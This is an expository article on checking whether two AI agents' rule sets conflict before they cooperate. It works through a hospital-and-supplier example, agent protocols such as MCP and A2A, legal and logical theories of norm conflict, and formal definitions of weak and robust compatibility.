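# Checking whether two AI agents' rules conflict before they cooperate

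## Agents, rules and the check before cooperation

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model plans a step towards a goal, takes that step through a tool (such as a database query, an email or a payment), observes the result and plans again. Organisations have begun to give agents work that involves other organisations, such as asking for prices, placing orders and passing on records. If the other organisation also uses an agent, the two agents act for different owners under different rules. Halfway through a task, one agent may be unable to obey its own rules unless the other breaks one of its rules. A check before cooperation compares the two sets of rules to find out whether this could happen.

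Research on the problem predates language models. Computer scientists who study multi-agent systems, in which several programs act independently and affect one another, have long written rules for such programs in formal notation and built methods for comparing those rules. Unlike the earlier programs, today's agents read ordinary English and handle everyday business.

In an August 2026 report for the Australian government's industry department, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that when agents from different organisations interact, neither side can inspect how the other has designed or configured its agent. Each side's logs and monitoring also stop at its own boundary. A hospital therefore cannot look up the rules of a supplier's agent and depends on what the supplier chooses to disclose. Once an agent has sent data or committed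 to a purchase across the boundary, its owner cannot reverse the step without the other side's cooperation, a contractual dispute procedure or legal action, all of which run at human speed. If the owners discover a conflict between their agents' rules only after the first confidential message has gone out, part of the harm is already done.

Even if two agents exchange their rules frankly, they could still misunderstand each other. Reid and colleagues give the example of a coffee order in a format that both agents accept, with a delivery date of 03-07-2026 and a quantity of 18. The buyer's agent means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier's agent prepares 18 crates for 3 July. Two organisations could just as easily attach different meanings to "patient data" or "binding quote".

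These warnings concern a practice that has barely begun. Reid and colleagues consulted firms in mid-2026 and found that few deliberately connect several agents, even internally, and that customer-facing agents mostly do narrow jobs under strict limits. Purchasing comes closest to the situation this report considers. Pactum runs agents that negotiate with Walmart's suppliers within set bounds. A human still negotiates for the supplier, but Reid and colleagues regard using an agent there too as a near-term extension of a working system.

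### What a rule is

A rule states that an agent must do something (an obligation), must not do it (a prohibition) or may do it (a permission). The research literature calls these rules norms. *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (Kampik, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) uses the word in this sense and adds dispensations, which release an agent from a duty it would otherwise have.

Every rule has a bearer, the agent whose conduct it governs. Many rules have a condition, which limits them to certain situations, and a deadline, which sets by when or for how long the bearer must act. Kampik and colleagues describe a vaccination centre that must use up a batch of doses within a set time of taking it out of cold storage, because thawed vaccine soon spoils. The centre is the bearer, taking the batch out is the condition, and the shelf life sets the deadline. All the rules that bind an agent,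 whoever wrote them, make up its rule set.

How much permissions matter depends on the default, even though they demand nothing of anyone. By default, an agent may do either whatever no rule forbids or only what some rule expressly allows. The same rule set can allow a sale under the first convention and block it under the second.

Rules differ from goals. A purchasing agent's goal might be to have a drug delivered by Friday at the lowest price. The agent can miss that goal without doing anything wrong, or reach it by breaking a rule. Two agents can compromise on their goals, as when a buyer who hopes to pay 90 and a seller who hopes for 110 settle at 100. But an agent can't compromise on a strict prohibition, which only someone with authority over the rule can relax.

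A rule also doesn't guarantee that an agent will follow it. Kampik and colleagues distinguish agents that have no knowledge of their rules, and so must be constrained by outside software, from "norm-aware" agents, which may weigh a rule against their goals, the penalty for breaking it and the likelihood of enforcement. Comparing rule sets can establish that two agents are both able to comply, but not that they will.

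### A hospital and a supplier

Suppose a hospital's purchasing agent, H, has the task of buying a controlled drug, such as morphine, from a supplier's sales agent, S. The first three rules below bind H and the last two bind S. Anything no rule forbids is allowed.

| Rule | Content | Kind | Condition or deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | Never send patient data outside the hospital | Prohibition | Holds at all times |
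| H2 | Obtain a binding quote before ordering | Obligation | Due before any order goes out |
| H3 | Keep every message for five years | Obligation | Runs for five years from each message |
| S1 | Give no binding quote for a controlled drug until told which patient it is for | Prohibition | Covers controlled drugs only; ends once S knows the patient |
| S2 | Delete buyers' personal data after 30 days | Obligation | Starts when S receives the data; falls due after 30 days |

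S is the bearer of S1, which puts no duty on H. H breaks none of the supplier's rules by keeping quiet about the patient. H could follow its three rules with most suppliers, and S could follow its two with most buyers.

H1 and S1 are in tension over the patient's identity, and H3 and S2 over how long to store what the two agents exchange. Whether either pair conflicts depends on the definition of a conflict. Even if a pair does conflict, the sale may still be possible, because the two agents may be able to avoid the conflict in practice.

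### Where an agent's rules come from

An AI agent in 2026 gets its rules from at least four sources. The developer of the underlying model writes a model specification, which describes how the model should behave whoever uses it. Examples are OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The operator, the business that deploys the model, adds a system prompt, which the model receives before any conversation and which describes its job. H2 might appear there as a line of plain English. The owner's access policy sets the agent's payment limits and which files and tools it can use. The law also applies to the whole arrangement. For instance, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation forbids organisations to keep personal data in identifiable form for longer than their purpose requires, and a company lawyer might well turn that into a fixed number of days, as in S2.

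These sources work in different ways. Software enforces an access policy from outside the model, so an agent without the key to a database cannot open it, whatever the model decides. A system prompt's effect depends on how the model interprets it, and Reid and colleagues describe a "specification-execution gap" between what an instruction's writer meant and how the agent interprets it in use. The law binds the hospital and the supplier. Nobody can fine or dismiss a program, so people in each organisation have to translate its legal duties into instructions that an agent can follow, which may be stricter or looser than the statute.

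So before anyone can compare H's rules with S's, someone has to collect H's rules from several documents by different authors, some of whom were not writing with hospitals in mind. These documents may conflict with each other. Kampik and colleagues describe a patient who asks for an early vaccination near his home in one state, while his clinic and medical record are in another. To decide whether he is eligible, the vaccination centre may have to combine several policies and resolve the inconsistencies between them. The eligibility policy can also change whenever a new variant of the virus appears.

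### Checking before the task and during it

A static check compares rule sets before the agents act. A runtime check tests each action against the rules when an agent proposes it.

Suppose H drafts a message that names a patient, and a filter on the hospital's outgoing mail blocks it, so H has kept to H1. This runtime check has the great advantage of examining an actual message in its actual circumstances, but its result covers only that message. It doesn't show whether H had any permissible way to complete the purchase, and by the time the message is blocked, H may have turned other suppliers away while a ward waits for the drug. A static check covers the whole task, but it needs both rule sets, an agreed reading of their terms and some account of what the agents might do, and its result can be no more reliable than these inputs.

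In *Requirements for Agent Session Establishment, Capability Negotiation, and Sessionless Interaction*, Feng (2026) proposes that two agents must agree on the capabilities they will make available to each other before a session can begin. To use those capabilities, an agent also needs authorisation for the specific operation, which the other side can grant, refuse, restrict or later revoke. If the agents fail to agree on an operation, it does not go ahead, but the session may continue.

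Feng's scheme protects well against unauthorised actions but much less well against dead ends. H and S could agree that S gives quotes and H places orders, open a session, and discover a few messages later that S will not authorise the quote on any terms H can accept. Their declared capabilities matched, but their rules for using them conflicted, and nobody had compared those rules.

### What agents exchange when they meet

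Two well-known protocols show how much agents currently disclose. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects an agent to tools and data sources. According to *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), it standardises the channel, how capabilities are registered, and the structured messages an agent uses to call a tool. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in 2025, connects agents with one another. One of its principles is "opaque execution", which means that agents cooperate using the capabilities they declare and the information they exchange, without having to share their internal reasoning, plans or tool implementations (*Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*).

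An A2A agent introduces itself with an Agent Card, a structured file that other agents can read. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for version 1 of the protocol, gives the full list of fields. Every card must have:

- a name, a description and a version number;
- the addresses at which other agents can reach the agent;
- the optional protocol features it supports;
- the media types it accepts and produces;
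- its skills, each with a description and some keywords.

A card may also identify the provider, state how callers must authenticate themselves, link to documentation and carry digital signatures. No field is meant for the obligations, prohibitions or permissions that govern the agent's own conduct. Storyteq's *Agent contract specification*, which documents a commercial platform that uses the card's earlier version 0.3, states that the card lists neither an agent's permissions nor its permitted tools, and that the platform controls tool access separately.

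The supplier could write in the free-text description that S quotes for controlled drugs only when it knows the patient, but ordinary software would have no reason to treat that sentence as a rule. A better candidate is an extension, an add-on to the protocol that a card can mark as required. A client must understand and comply with a required extension to deal with the agent. Hospitals and suppliers could in principle design an extension for exchanging rule sets, but they would have to invent the vocabulary themselves, since the extension field consists of an identifier, a description, the "required" mark and a slot for settings.

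If H and S exchanged cards today, H might learn that S sells medicines and issues quotes, but it would not learn about S1. The messages that followed would be well formed but could still be misunderstood because, Yuan and colleagues conclude, most of the 18 protocols they surveyed offer little help with clarifying requests or verifying that both sides understand them the same way. For example, MCP and A2A have no built-in procedure that an agent told to book a flight to Springfield could use to ask which Springfield.

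Some engineers want agents to disclose more. Their proposals are Internet-Drafts, working documents that individuals submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. These drafts expire after six months unless someone renews them. An agreed standard is some way off. At an IETF meeting in Vienna in July 2026, participants voted 154 to 51 to set up a working group on agent protocols but 124 to 38 against its proposed scope, the news site Forkast reported. These shows of hands are not binding, according to the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026).

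One of the drafts, Somoza's *Agent Trust Negotiation* (2026), contains a working static check. Somoza objects that most proposals describe only what an agent can do, and also requires each agent to declare what it will not do. Before a session starts, the two agents compute the overlap of their declarations field by field. They take the lower rate limit, keep data in regions that both allow, and use the stricter setting for calls to outside services. A refusal by either agent removes the capability entirely.

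This works for permissions and prohibitions, because an agent that stays within the stricter limit also stays within the looser one, but the same is not true of obligations. Somoza's draft has a field for whether data outlives the session, and the shorter-lived setting always prevails. An agent that must keep its messages for five years, such as H, could therefore end up with terms that forbid it from keeping anything. Each agent can also set preconditions that the other must meet. The procedure combines the two lists without checking whether all the preconditions can hold at once.

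Cui (2026), in *Cross-Domain Interoperability Framework for AI Agent Collaboration*, proposes a procedure for organisations whose policies conflict. They disclose the relevant parts of their policies, identify the conflicts, propose changes or exceptions, agree on a merged policy for the job at hand and enforce it. The steps after disclosure depend on identifying the conflicts, but Cui's draft covers this in one sentence and gives no method for doing it.

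## What counts as a conflict between rules

Software can't look for conflicts between rules until someone has defined what a conflict is. The simplest case is a single agent with several rules. *A Functional Taxonomy of Normative Conflict* (Hill, 1987) reports that most philosophers and legal theorists have relied on one test, the impossibility of joint compliance. Under this test, two rules conflict if the same person is subject to both and cannot comply with both.

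The test replaces each rule with a statement that the agent it applies to has obeyed it. "Smith, open the door" becomes "Smith opens the door", and "Smith, do not open the door" becomes "Smith does not open the door". Unlike commands, these statements can be true or false. They can't both be true, so Smith breaks one of the rules whatever he does.

Real cases this stark are rare. Hill's example is the *Case of the Sheriff of Middlesex* (1840), in which one authority ordered a sheriff to hand the proceeds of a forced sale to a creditor and another ordered him not to. Far more often, a person has two reasonable duties that circumstances make incompatible. In *Daly v. Liverpool* (1939), the court held that a bus driver's duty to drive carefully was, on the facts, incompatible with his duty to keep to the schedule. In Hill's invented figures, the route takes more than 75 minutes at a safe speed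 but the timetable allows 70, so the driver must fail in one duty or the other. This conflict is between two obligations, with no prohibition involved.

The test extends to any number of rules. A conflict is a situation in which the bearer cannot obey every rule in some group of rules that apply. To put this more exactly, take a situation *s* and list the courses of action open to the agent in it. For each applicable rule *r*, let C(*r*) be the set of those courses that comply with *r*. The rules r₁, r₂, …, rₙ conflict in *s* if no course of action belongs to all the sets:

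C(r₁) ∩ C(r₂) ∩ … ∩ C(rₙ) = ∅

The situation *s* is then a witness, a concrete case that proves the conflict exists. Under this definition, whether rules conflict depends on what the agent can do, so a new bypass could end the bus driver's conflict without any change to his rules.

Some pairs of rules only appear to conflict. Suppose the hospital tells H that if it sends patient data outside, it must inform the privacy officer within an hour. Rule H1 forbids sending the data, but H can obey both rules by never sending any. If it does send some, it has broken H1 but can still inform the officer on time. Logicians use the term "contrary-to-duty obligation" for a duty that arises when another is broken. Van Berkel and Straßer (2025), in *Reasoning With and About Normative Conflicts*, built a formal system that handles such duties alongside true dilemmas and exceptions to general rules, because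 most earlier systems did not model how these interact.

The hospital's H1 and the supplier's S1 do not conflict under this definition either, because each agent can obey its own rule. But the sale still stalls, so rules that bind different agents need a separate definition of conflict.

### Permissions that meet prohibitions

Suppose the hospital's purchasing manual permits H to tell suppliers which ward an order is for, but the hospital's privacy policy forbids it. Nobody can obey or disobey a permission, so it can't be turned into a statement that H obeys it. H violates neither document if it leaves out the ward's name.

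Elhag, Breuker and Brouwer, in *On the formal analysis of normative conflicts* (2000), used "conflict" for cases where one rule requires what another prohibits, since a violation is then certain. Where one rule permits what another prohibits, they used "inconsistency", since the agent can avoid a violation by not using the permission. This account of their paper comes from *Detection and Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Multi-agent Systems*, a 2017 survey by Santos, Zahn and colleagues. Many international lawyers hold a similar view of conflict. An essay on the international law site Völkerrechtsblog traces this view to Wilfred Jenks, who defined a conflict as the inability to follow two rules at the same time. Under that definition, a right or an exemption can never cause a conflict, because its holder can forgo it.

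Vranes (2006), in *The Definition of 'Norm Conflict' in International Law and Legal Theory*, considers this definition too narrow. For example, an environmental treaty may permit a country to restrict trade in a way that world trade rules prohibit. Lawyers have established principles for deciding which of two conflicting rules prevails, but they can't use these principles if the definition doesn't count the case as a conflict. The prohibition then applies without anyone weighing it against the permission.

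Hill also argues for a wider definition, citing American case law. In *Gibbons v. Ogden* (1824), Congress had licensed Gibbons to run steamboats in the coastal trade, while New York had given Ogden a monopoly in its own waters. Gibbons could have complied with both laws by staying in port, but the Supreme Court held that the state's law interfered with the federal one and struck it down. Hill concludes that rules conflict whenever one obstructs the purpose of another. On this view, even two permissions can conflict. He gives the example of a tax credit that encourages households to save energy and a deregulation of natural gas that foreseeably leads them to use more.

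Much of this disagreement comes from the two meanings of "may". It can mean only that the document does not forbid the action, or it can mean that the agent is free to act whatever other documents forbid. The law on the conduct of war permits a warring state to use force, even though the law on starting wars might prohibit it from fighting at all. The Lieber Institute's *Reconceptualizing Norm Conflict in International Law* points out that few lawyers see a conflict here. This is because the law on the conduct of war permits force only in the first sense. The licence in *Gibbons* gave permission in the second sense, because Congress intended Gibbons to be able to use it.

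The narrow definition suits a check on agents better than Hill's, which requires knowing the purpose of every rule, something rule books seldom state. The narrow definition also correctly identifies which rules conflict. Suppose H must order morphine today and the only supplier with stock insists on knowing the ward. H then faces a real conflict between its duty to order and the privacy policy, and deleting the permission from the manual would not remove it. A checker should still report inconsistencies separately, because an agent that has read only the manual may use the permission and break the policy. The manual's author may also have meant the permission as an exception to the policy, in which case someone has to decide which document prevails.

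### How far two rules overlap

Two rules can conflict only if some case falls under both. The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross distinguished three ways this can happen. Azevedo's *Uninormative conflicts in the general theory of normative conflicts* builds on his classification to develop a general account.

| Overlap | One rule | Another rule | Orders that cause a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total-total | Confirm every order by email | Confirm no order by email | All orders |
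| Total-partial | Confirm every order by email | Never confirm a controlled-drug order by email | All controlled-drug orders |
| Partial-partial (intersection) | Confirm every urgent order by email | Never confirm a controlled-drug order by email | Urgent controlled-drug orders |

A total-total overlap shows up with the first order. A total-partial overlap is often deliberate, since people commonly write a general rule and then a narrower exception to it. Partial-partial overlaps are the easiest to miss, because each rule may work without trouble for months. The author of the rule on urgent orders may never have thought about controlled drugs, and nobody notices the conflict until a ward runs out of morphine at night.

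### Direct and indirect conflicts

The rules in the table concern the same action, confirming by email, so a program can find the conflict by comparing their wording. Santos and colleagues call this a direct conflict. In an indirect conflict, the rules mention different actions that are connected in practice. Suppose H must attach the standard order form to every order. That duty doesn't mention patient data, and H1 doesn't mention forms. But if the form includes the patient's name, H can't send it without breaking H1.

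In the survey's symbolic version of this pattern, an agent must do *q*, must not do *p*, and *q* implies *p*. A checker can find the conflict only if someone has supplied the implication. A stated link between actions like this one is called a domain axiom. A domain axiom can also state that two actions exclude each other, in which case obligations to do both conflict. Checking the bus driver's rules, for instance, requires an axiom about how long the route takes.

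Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024) show in *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* that an obligation extends to more general descriptions of an action, while a prohibition extends to more specific ones. For example, someone who must wear a helmet must also wear head protection, and someone who must not help with the cooking must not help cook vegetables.

An order to help cook the vegetables conflicts with a ban on helping to cook, but an order to cook does not, because the cook can work alone. Similarly, if H must ask some supplier for a quote and must not deal with S, it can ask another supplier. Olson and colleagues find that earlier work on permissions wrongly saw a conflict between a rule that someone must cook on Monday and a rule that helping to cook is optional, even though the duty to cook does not require helping. A checker that reports every overlap between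 a general rule and a specific one will therefore raise false alarms.

### Conflicts that depend on the situation

Some conflicts arise every time a rule applies, while others arise only in a particular combination of circumstances. In Azevedo's example of the second kind, one rule requires a moving vehicle to stop at a stop sign, and another forbids it to stop near a government building. Drivers can obey both rules unless there is a stop sign near a government building.

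Some legal theorists hold that such a conflict exists only once the facts bring it about. Azevedo rejects this and follows Giovanni Battista Ratti, who showed how to find a conflict from the rules alone. A rule for all moving vehicles at stop signs also covers those at stop signs near government buildings, and a rule for all moving vehicles near government buildings also covers those at stop signs. Once each rule includes the other's condition, both describe the same case and give opposite instructions for it. It then remains only to check whether that case is possible.

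A static check depends on this result, because it means a conflict can be found before it strands a driver. But Ratti's method combines only the conditions that the rules contain. The bus driver's duties have no conditions about traffic or roadworks, so the method finds no conflict between them. Someone could still foresee the conflict in principle, but only if they thought of slow traffic and knew how long the route takes.

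Whether rules conflict can also depend on when events happen. Suppose H must update an order whenever the ward changes its request, and must not alter an order after sending it. H can obey both rules if the ward changes its request before H sends the order, but not if the change comes afterwards. Belchior, Santos and Silva describe two ways of finding such conflicts while a system is still being designed. The designer can write sample sequences of events for the software to test, or the software can look for potential conflicts and generate the sequences that would trigger them. Designers will tend to write sequences they already have in mind, so the second approach is more likely to find conflicts they didn't expect.

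### Why testing pairs is not enough

The legal test compares two rules at a time. Santos and colleagues reviewed more than two dozen papers on conflict-detection software and found that every method in them could also detect only conflicts between two rules.

Suppose S has to arrange a single delivery of morphine, and three rules restrict the day:

- the drivers' rota requires Monday or Tuesday;
- the security contract requires Tuesday or Wednesday;
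- the pharmacy's receiving hours require Monday or Wednesday.

Tuesday suits the rota and the security contract. Wednesday suits the security contract and the pharmacy, and Monday suits the pharmacy and the rota. Every pair of rules passes the test, but no day satisfies all three. A program that compared only pairs would report that S had no conflict, even though S could not deliver without breaking a rule.

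Testing rules in pairs would be enough if every rule required or forbade one definite action and no action affected another. But when a rule leaves a choice, pairwise tests can miss a conflict, because each pair of rules may be satisfied by a different choice while no choice satisfies all the rules together. Facts that link several actions can have the same effect, such as a budget that covers any two of three required purchases but not all three.

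Testing every possible group is impractical for long rule sets. Twenty rules form 190 pairs but more than a million groups of two or more. A course of action that complies with all the rules that apply in a situation also complies with every smaller group of them. A checker can therefore test all the applicable rules together and look for the smallest conflicting group only if that test fails, so that people know which rules to change. In the delivery example, relaxing any one of the three rules would resolve the conflict.

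A single rule can also create a conflict. Azevedo discusses a doctor who must help every patient in need and has two patients having heart attacks at the same time, both needing immediate care. The rule is consistent, but it applies to each patient, and the doctor can't follow it for both. An agent that must answer every urgent request within a minute has the same problem if a hundred requests arrive at once. A checker therefore has to count each application of a rule separately.

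### Marcus's definition of consistency

The philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus argued in 1980 that a set of rules can be consistent even if someone who holds them sometimes cannot obey them all. She called a set of rules consistent if there is some possible world in which people could obey all of them in all the circumstances of that world. She was defending the view that moral dilemmas are real. As Greenspan (1983) explains, Marcus held that a doctor with two equally needy patients ought to save each, although he cannot save both. His moral code is still consistent, because there could be a world in which two such patients never need him at once.

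The hospital's agent, H, has two more rules. It must place every urgent order within ten minutes of the ward's request, and it must not order a controlled drug without a pharmacist's signature. In a world where a pharmacist is always free to sign, H can obey both rules every time, so Marcus's definition counts them as consistent. In the actual hospital, one pharmacist works at night and is sometimes busy with an emergency for half an hour. If a ward urgently requests morphine during that half-hour, H must either order without a signature or miss the deadline.

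Conditional rules can pass Marcus's test even more easily. Suppose one rule requires H to pay any deposit a supplier asks for, and another forbids H to pay it. H cannot break either rule in a possible world where no supplier ever asks for a deposit, so the rules are consistent by Marcus's definition, although H will break one of them the first time a supplier asks.

None of this counts against Marcus's argument about morality, since she needed only to show that a dilemma does not prove a code incoherent. But her definition is far too weak for a check before cooperation, because the agents have to work in this world. The opposite standard, that no conflict may arise in any conceivable situation, is too strong, because almost any two duties clash in some imaginable emergency and nearly every rule set would fail. A useful check covers a stated range of situations, such as every order the hospital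 might place with its present night staffing, and looks for a conflict in any of them. If it finds none, the rules don't conflict within that range but may still conflict outside it.

### Why standard deontic logic rules out conflicts

Logicians have a formal language for rules, called deontic logic, in which O*p* means that *p* is obligatory. It might seem the obvious tool for describing a conflict. The sheriff's predicament, for instance, would be O*p* together with O¬*p*, where *p* stands for "the sheriff pays the creditor" and ¬ means "not". But the standard version of the logic contains a principle known as axiom D:

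O*p* → ¬O¬*p*

Under axiom D of standard deontic logic, if *p* is obligatory (O*p*), then not-*p* is not obligatory (O¬*p* is false). The sheriff's two orders make both O*p* and O¬*p* true, so an accurate description of his situation is a contradiction in this logic.

The axiom comes from how the logic explains obligation. As Olson and colleagues summarise it, *p* is obligatory if it is true in every ideal world, roughly a world in which everything is as it ought to be. If both *p* and not-*p* were obligatory, every ideal world would have to contain a sheriff who both pays and does not pay. No such world is possible, so there would be no ideal worlds. Axiom D amounts to assuming that at least one exists.

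Dropping the axiom seems an easy remedy, but the rest of the logic then produces absurd results, in four steps:

1. The sheriff must pay, and he must not pay: O*p* and O¬*p*.
2. The logic combines separate obligations into one, so he must both pay and not pay: O(*p* ∧ ¬*p*).
3. In ordinary logic a contradiction implies every statement, so *p* ∧ ¬*p* implies any *q* whatever.
4. Whatever an obligatory thing implies is also obligatory, so O*q*.

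Since *q* can be anything, the sheriff must both burn down the courthouse and not burn it down. Logicians call this deontic explosion. If H's rules about keeping and deleting messages conflicted, then by the same reasoning H would have to publish every patient's file. A checker built on this logic could not give a sensible answer about any other part of the purchase.

A logic that tolerates conflicts therefore has to block one of the steps, and each option has a drawback. For example, a logic that no longer combines obligations loses some conclusions it should keep. If H must ask either S or a rival firm for a quote, and must not ask the rival, H should be able to conclude that it must ask S, but that requires combining the two obligations. Strasser, Beirlaen and Meheus (2012) accept that logicians need systems that stay informative when obligations conflict. The difficulty is weakening the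 logic by the right amount. *Normative conflicts and the logic of 'ought'* (2009) examines several earlier proposals, finds that each fails at least one of three criteria, and offers a new logic that meets all three.

Some philosophers keep the axiom and deny that the conflicts exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, Kant and Mill both assumed that an adequate moral theory leaves no room for genuine dilemmas. *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics* (1978) defends that assumption and points out that anyone who accepts dilemmas must give up several plausible principles of standard deontic logic. Whatever its merits in ethics, the argument has little force for an agent's rule set. A moral theory is supposed to settle what a person ought to do, all things considered, whereas H's rules come from a software developer, a hospital manager and a legislature,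 who did not agree to keep them consistent. The legal theorist Hans Kelsen took a similar view of law late in his life, concluding that two equally valid rules can conflict because the principle of non-contradiction does not apply to rules, as Carpentier explains in *Kelsen on Derogation and Normative Conflicts*.

Software can avoid the problem by keeping a rule separate from the claim that whoever it applies to ought to follow it. "The first order requires the sheriff to pay" and "the second order forbids him to pay" are both true, and together they don't imply anything about unrelated matters such as courthouses. The checker can store the rules in this form, translate each one into a statement that the rule is obeyed, and use ordinary logic to test whether all those statements could be true together in a given situation. If they could not, the checker has found a conflict, and it can still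 reason about the rest of the task.

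## What makes two agents' rule sets compatible

The test of joint compliance is meant for rules that bind a single agent, so applying it to H and S together can mislead. Two rules that no single agent could obey together may cause no trouble when they bind different agents, and rules that don't contradict each other may still make a purchase impossible.

### Keeping and deleting the same message

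H3 (keep every message for five years) binds only H, and S2 (delete buyers' personal data after 30 days) binds only S, so neither agent is subject to both. An agent subject to both would have to break one as soon as a message containing a buyer's name was 30 days old.

A trace, which is a finite sequence of the agents' actions in order, shows how they can both comply. Suppose H buys paracetamol, which is not a controlled drug:

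1. H asks S for a binding quote.
2. S gives one.
3. H sends an order naming the pharmacist who will receive the goods.
4. S delivers the paracetamol.
5. After 30 days, S deletes the pharmacist's name from its copy of the order.
6. Five years later, H still has its own copies of all the messages.

Neither agent has broken a rule. If a checker recorded the two rules as "keep messages" and "delete data", without noting which agent each one applies to, it would wrongly report a conflict here.

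The result depends on H and S having separate copies. If they used a shared ordering portal that held the only record, S's deletion would destroy what H had to keep. The rules would also conflict if H3 required H to make sure its suppliers kept the messages too. A checker must therefore determine who must act, what they must act on, and whether one agent's action changes what the other can do.

### Three rules that block every order

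Now suppose H wants morphine, so that H1 (send out no patient data), H2 (get a binding quote before ordering) and S1 (give no such quote until told the patient) all apply. Assume that S delivers only what H has ordered, that only H could tell S about the patient, and that naming the patient counts as sending patient data. (Whether a coded patient number would count as well depends on what "patient data" means.) The main possibilities are these:

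| Trace | H | S | Morphine delivered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H asks, S quotes, H orders, S delivers | Complies | Breaks S1 | Yes |
| H asks, H orders without a quote, S delivers | Breaks H2 | Complies | Yes |
| H asks, H names the patient, S quotes, H orders, S delivers | Breaks H1 | Complies | Yes |
| H asks, S declines to quote | Complies | Complies | No |
| Nobody does anything | Complies | Complies | No |

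Every trace that ends in a delivery breaks at least one of the rules H1, H2 and S1. S delivers only after an order, H2 requires a quote before the order, S1 requires the patient's identity before the quote, and H1 forbids H to reveal that identity.

If any one of these rules were removed, one of the first three traces would be acceptable, so comparing the rules in pairs would not reveal the problem. Comparing all three at once would not reveal it either, because the last two traces comply with every rule. H and S can always obey their rules by not trading, so the checker can detect the problem only if it also takes the agents' goals into account.

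### Weak compatibility

Let C_H be the set of traces in which H breaks none of its rules, C_S the set in which S breaks none of its rules, and T the set in which the agents complete the task. Two rule sets are weakly compatible for that task if at least one trace belongs to all three sets:

C_H ∩ C_S ∩ T ≠ ∅

Any such trace proves compatibility. The paracetamol trace is one, so the two rule sets are weakly compatible for buying paracetamol. The intersection is empty for buying morphine. The same rules give different results for the two tasks, so it makes no sense to certify two agents as compatible without naming the task.

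T is essential because C_H ∩ C_S on its own is almost never empty. An agent that does nothing obeys every prohibition in its rule set. In this example it also violates no obligations, because H2 applies only when H orders, and H3 and S2 apply only when there is something to keep or delete. Without T, the check would approve any two agents whose rules let them ignore each other.

Karpas, Shleyfman and Tennenholtz (2017), in *Automated Verification of Social Law Robustness in STRIPS*, similarly consider a social law useful only if every agent can still reach its goal. Social laws are restrictions that a designer places on agents so that they don't get in each other's way. In the paper's example, technicians share a set of tools and must return each one to the toolbox after use. That law still allows a deadlock in which one technician holds tool A and waits for tool B, while another holds B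 and waits for A. Limiting each technician to one tool at a time prevents the deadlock. Forbidding technicians to pick up any tools would also prevent it, but then they couldn't make repairs.

T keeps the task separate from H's rules. If the task were instead one of those rules, such as "obtain the morphine by Friday", doing nothing would break it, and the checker would report a conflict. This would misrepresent H's position if the hospital allows H to give up and pass the problem to a pharmacist. It would also hide from the hospital whether the agents can't finish the task, which wastes time, or can't avoid breaking a rule, in which case they should not start.

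The checker should also follow each trace until every deadline it triggers has passed, which for H3 means five years. If the paracetamol trace stopped at the delivery, S2 would not yet be due, and the trace would pass even if S could not delete anything.

### Conflicting goals and conflicting rules

Weak compatibility is different from having compatible goals. *Dynamic Conflict Resolution Using Justification Based Reasoning* (Damm, Fränzle and colleagues, 2019) studies self-driving cars, such as one trying to change lanes to avoid an obstacle while a faster car approaches from behind. The paper defines two agents as in conflict if each could achieve all its goals with the other's help but they cannot both do so.

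H wants to buy morphine and S wants to sell it, so their goals alone don't conflict. But if each agent's rules count among its goals, H and S fit the definition of conflict exactly. H could buy within its rules if S quoted a price without knowing who the patient was, and S could sell within its rules if H named the patient, but one sale can't meet both conditions.

Damm and colleagues propose that the cars first share what they have observed, then their strategies, then their goals. If that isn't enough, they negotiate over which goals to give up. Sharing information resolves many traffic conflicts, because a driver often needs to know only whether the other car will slow down. H and S would still have their difficulty even if each knew everything about the other. Negotiation would not help them either, because neither agent has the authority to give up one of its owner's rules.

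### Robust compatibility

Weak compatibility requires only one successful trace, and the agents may not follow it. Suppose H wants paracetamol again, and another rule requires S to answer every price request within a day, with either a binding quote or an estimate. The rule sets are weakly compatible because the purchase can go ahead if S sends a binding quote. But if S sends an estimate, H2 prevents H from ordering, and the hospital is left without paracetamol even though both agents have followed their rules.

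Ruling this out requires comparing strategies as well as traces. A strategy is a plan that fixes an agent's next action for every trace that could have occurred so far. It is compliant if an agent that follows it is never the first to break a rule. Let Σ_H and Σ_S be the sets of compliant strategies for H and S, and let play(σ_H, σ_S) be the trace that results when H follows σ_H and S follows σ_S. The two rule sets are robustly compatible if

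∃σ_H ∈ Σ_H such that ∀σ_S ∈ Σ_S: play(σ_H, σ_S) ∈ T

and the same is true with the agents' roles exchanged. In words, each agent has a compliant strategy that completes the task against every compliant strategy the other might follow. Each must be able to choose this strategy without knowing the other's. Robust compatibility implies weak compatibility, because two such strategies together produce a trace that completes the task without either agent breaking a rule.

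In the paracetamol example, H has no strategy of this kind, because S can comply by sending an estimate every time. A rule requiring S to answer a request for a binding quote with a binding quote would remove that obstacle.

A more general problem is that a supplier with no duty to reply can stay silent without breaking a rule, and H can't buy from a supplier that never replies. Two rule sets that contain only prohibitions can therefore never be robustly compatible for a purchase. S needs duties to answer requests and to deliver what H orders. The definition applies to both agents, so H also needs a duty to go ahead with the purchase once it has an acceptable quote. A hospital may not want to impose that duty if it wants to stay free to shop around.

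### Assuming that agents keep going

Chopra and Singh (2007), in *Interoperation in Protocol Enactment*, avoid the problem of silence by assuming that an agent will eventually take a step if it can. They represent each agent as a diagram of states connected by the messages it can send and receive, then combine the two diagrams into one. The agents are interoperable if they can reach a final state from every joint state they might enter.

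One successful path from the start does not make two rule sets compatible. In one of their examples, one agent may send either *x* or *y*, but the other can receive only *y*. The exchange succeeds if the sender chooses *y*, but if it chooses *x*, the receiver waits forever, so the pair fails the test. H and S have the same problem with quotes and estimates.

In these models each message can occur only once, so agents that pass the test and keep taking steps must eventually finish. This would not be guaranteed if H could ask for a quote repeatedly. A final state would always be reachable, because S might send a binding quote next time, but S could also keep sending estimates forever. The agents would then pass a test that checks only whether a final state is reachable, even though they are not robustly compatible.

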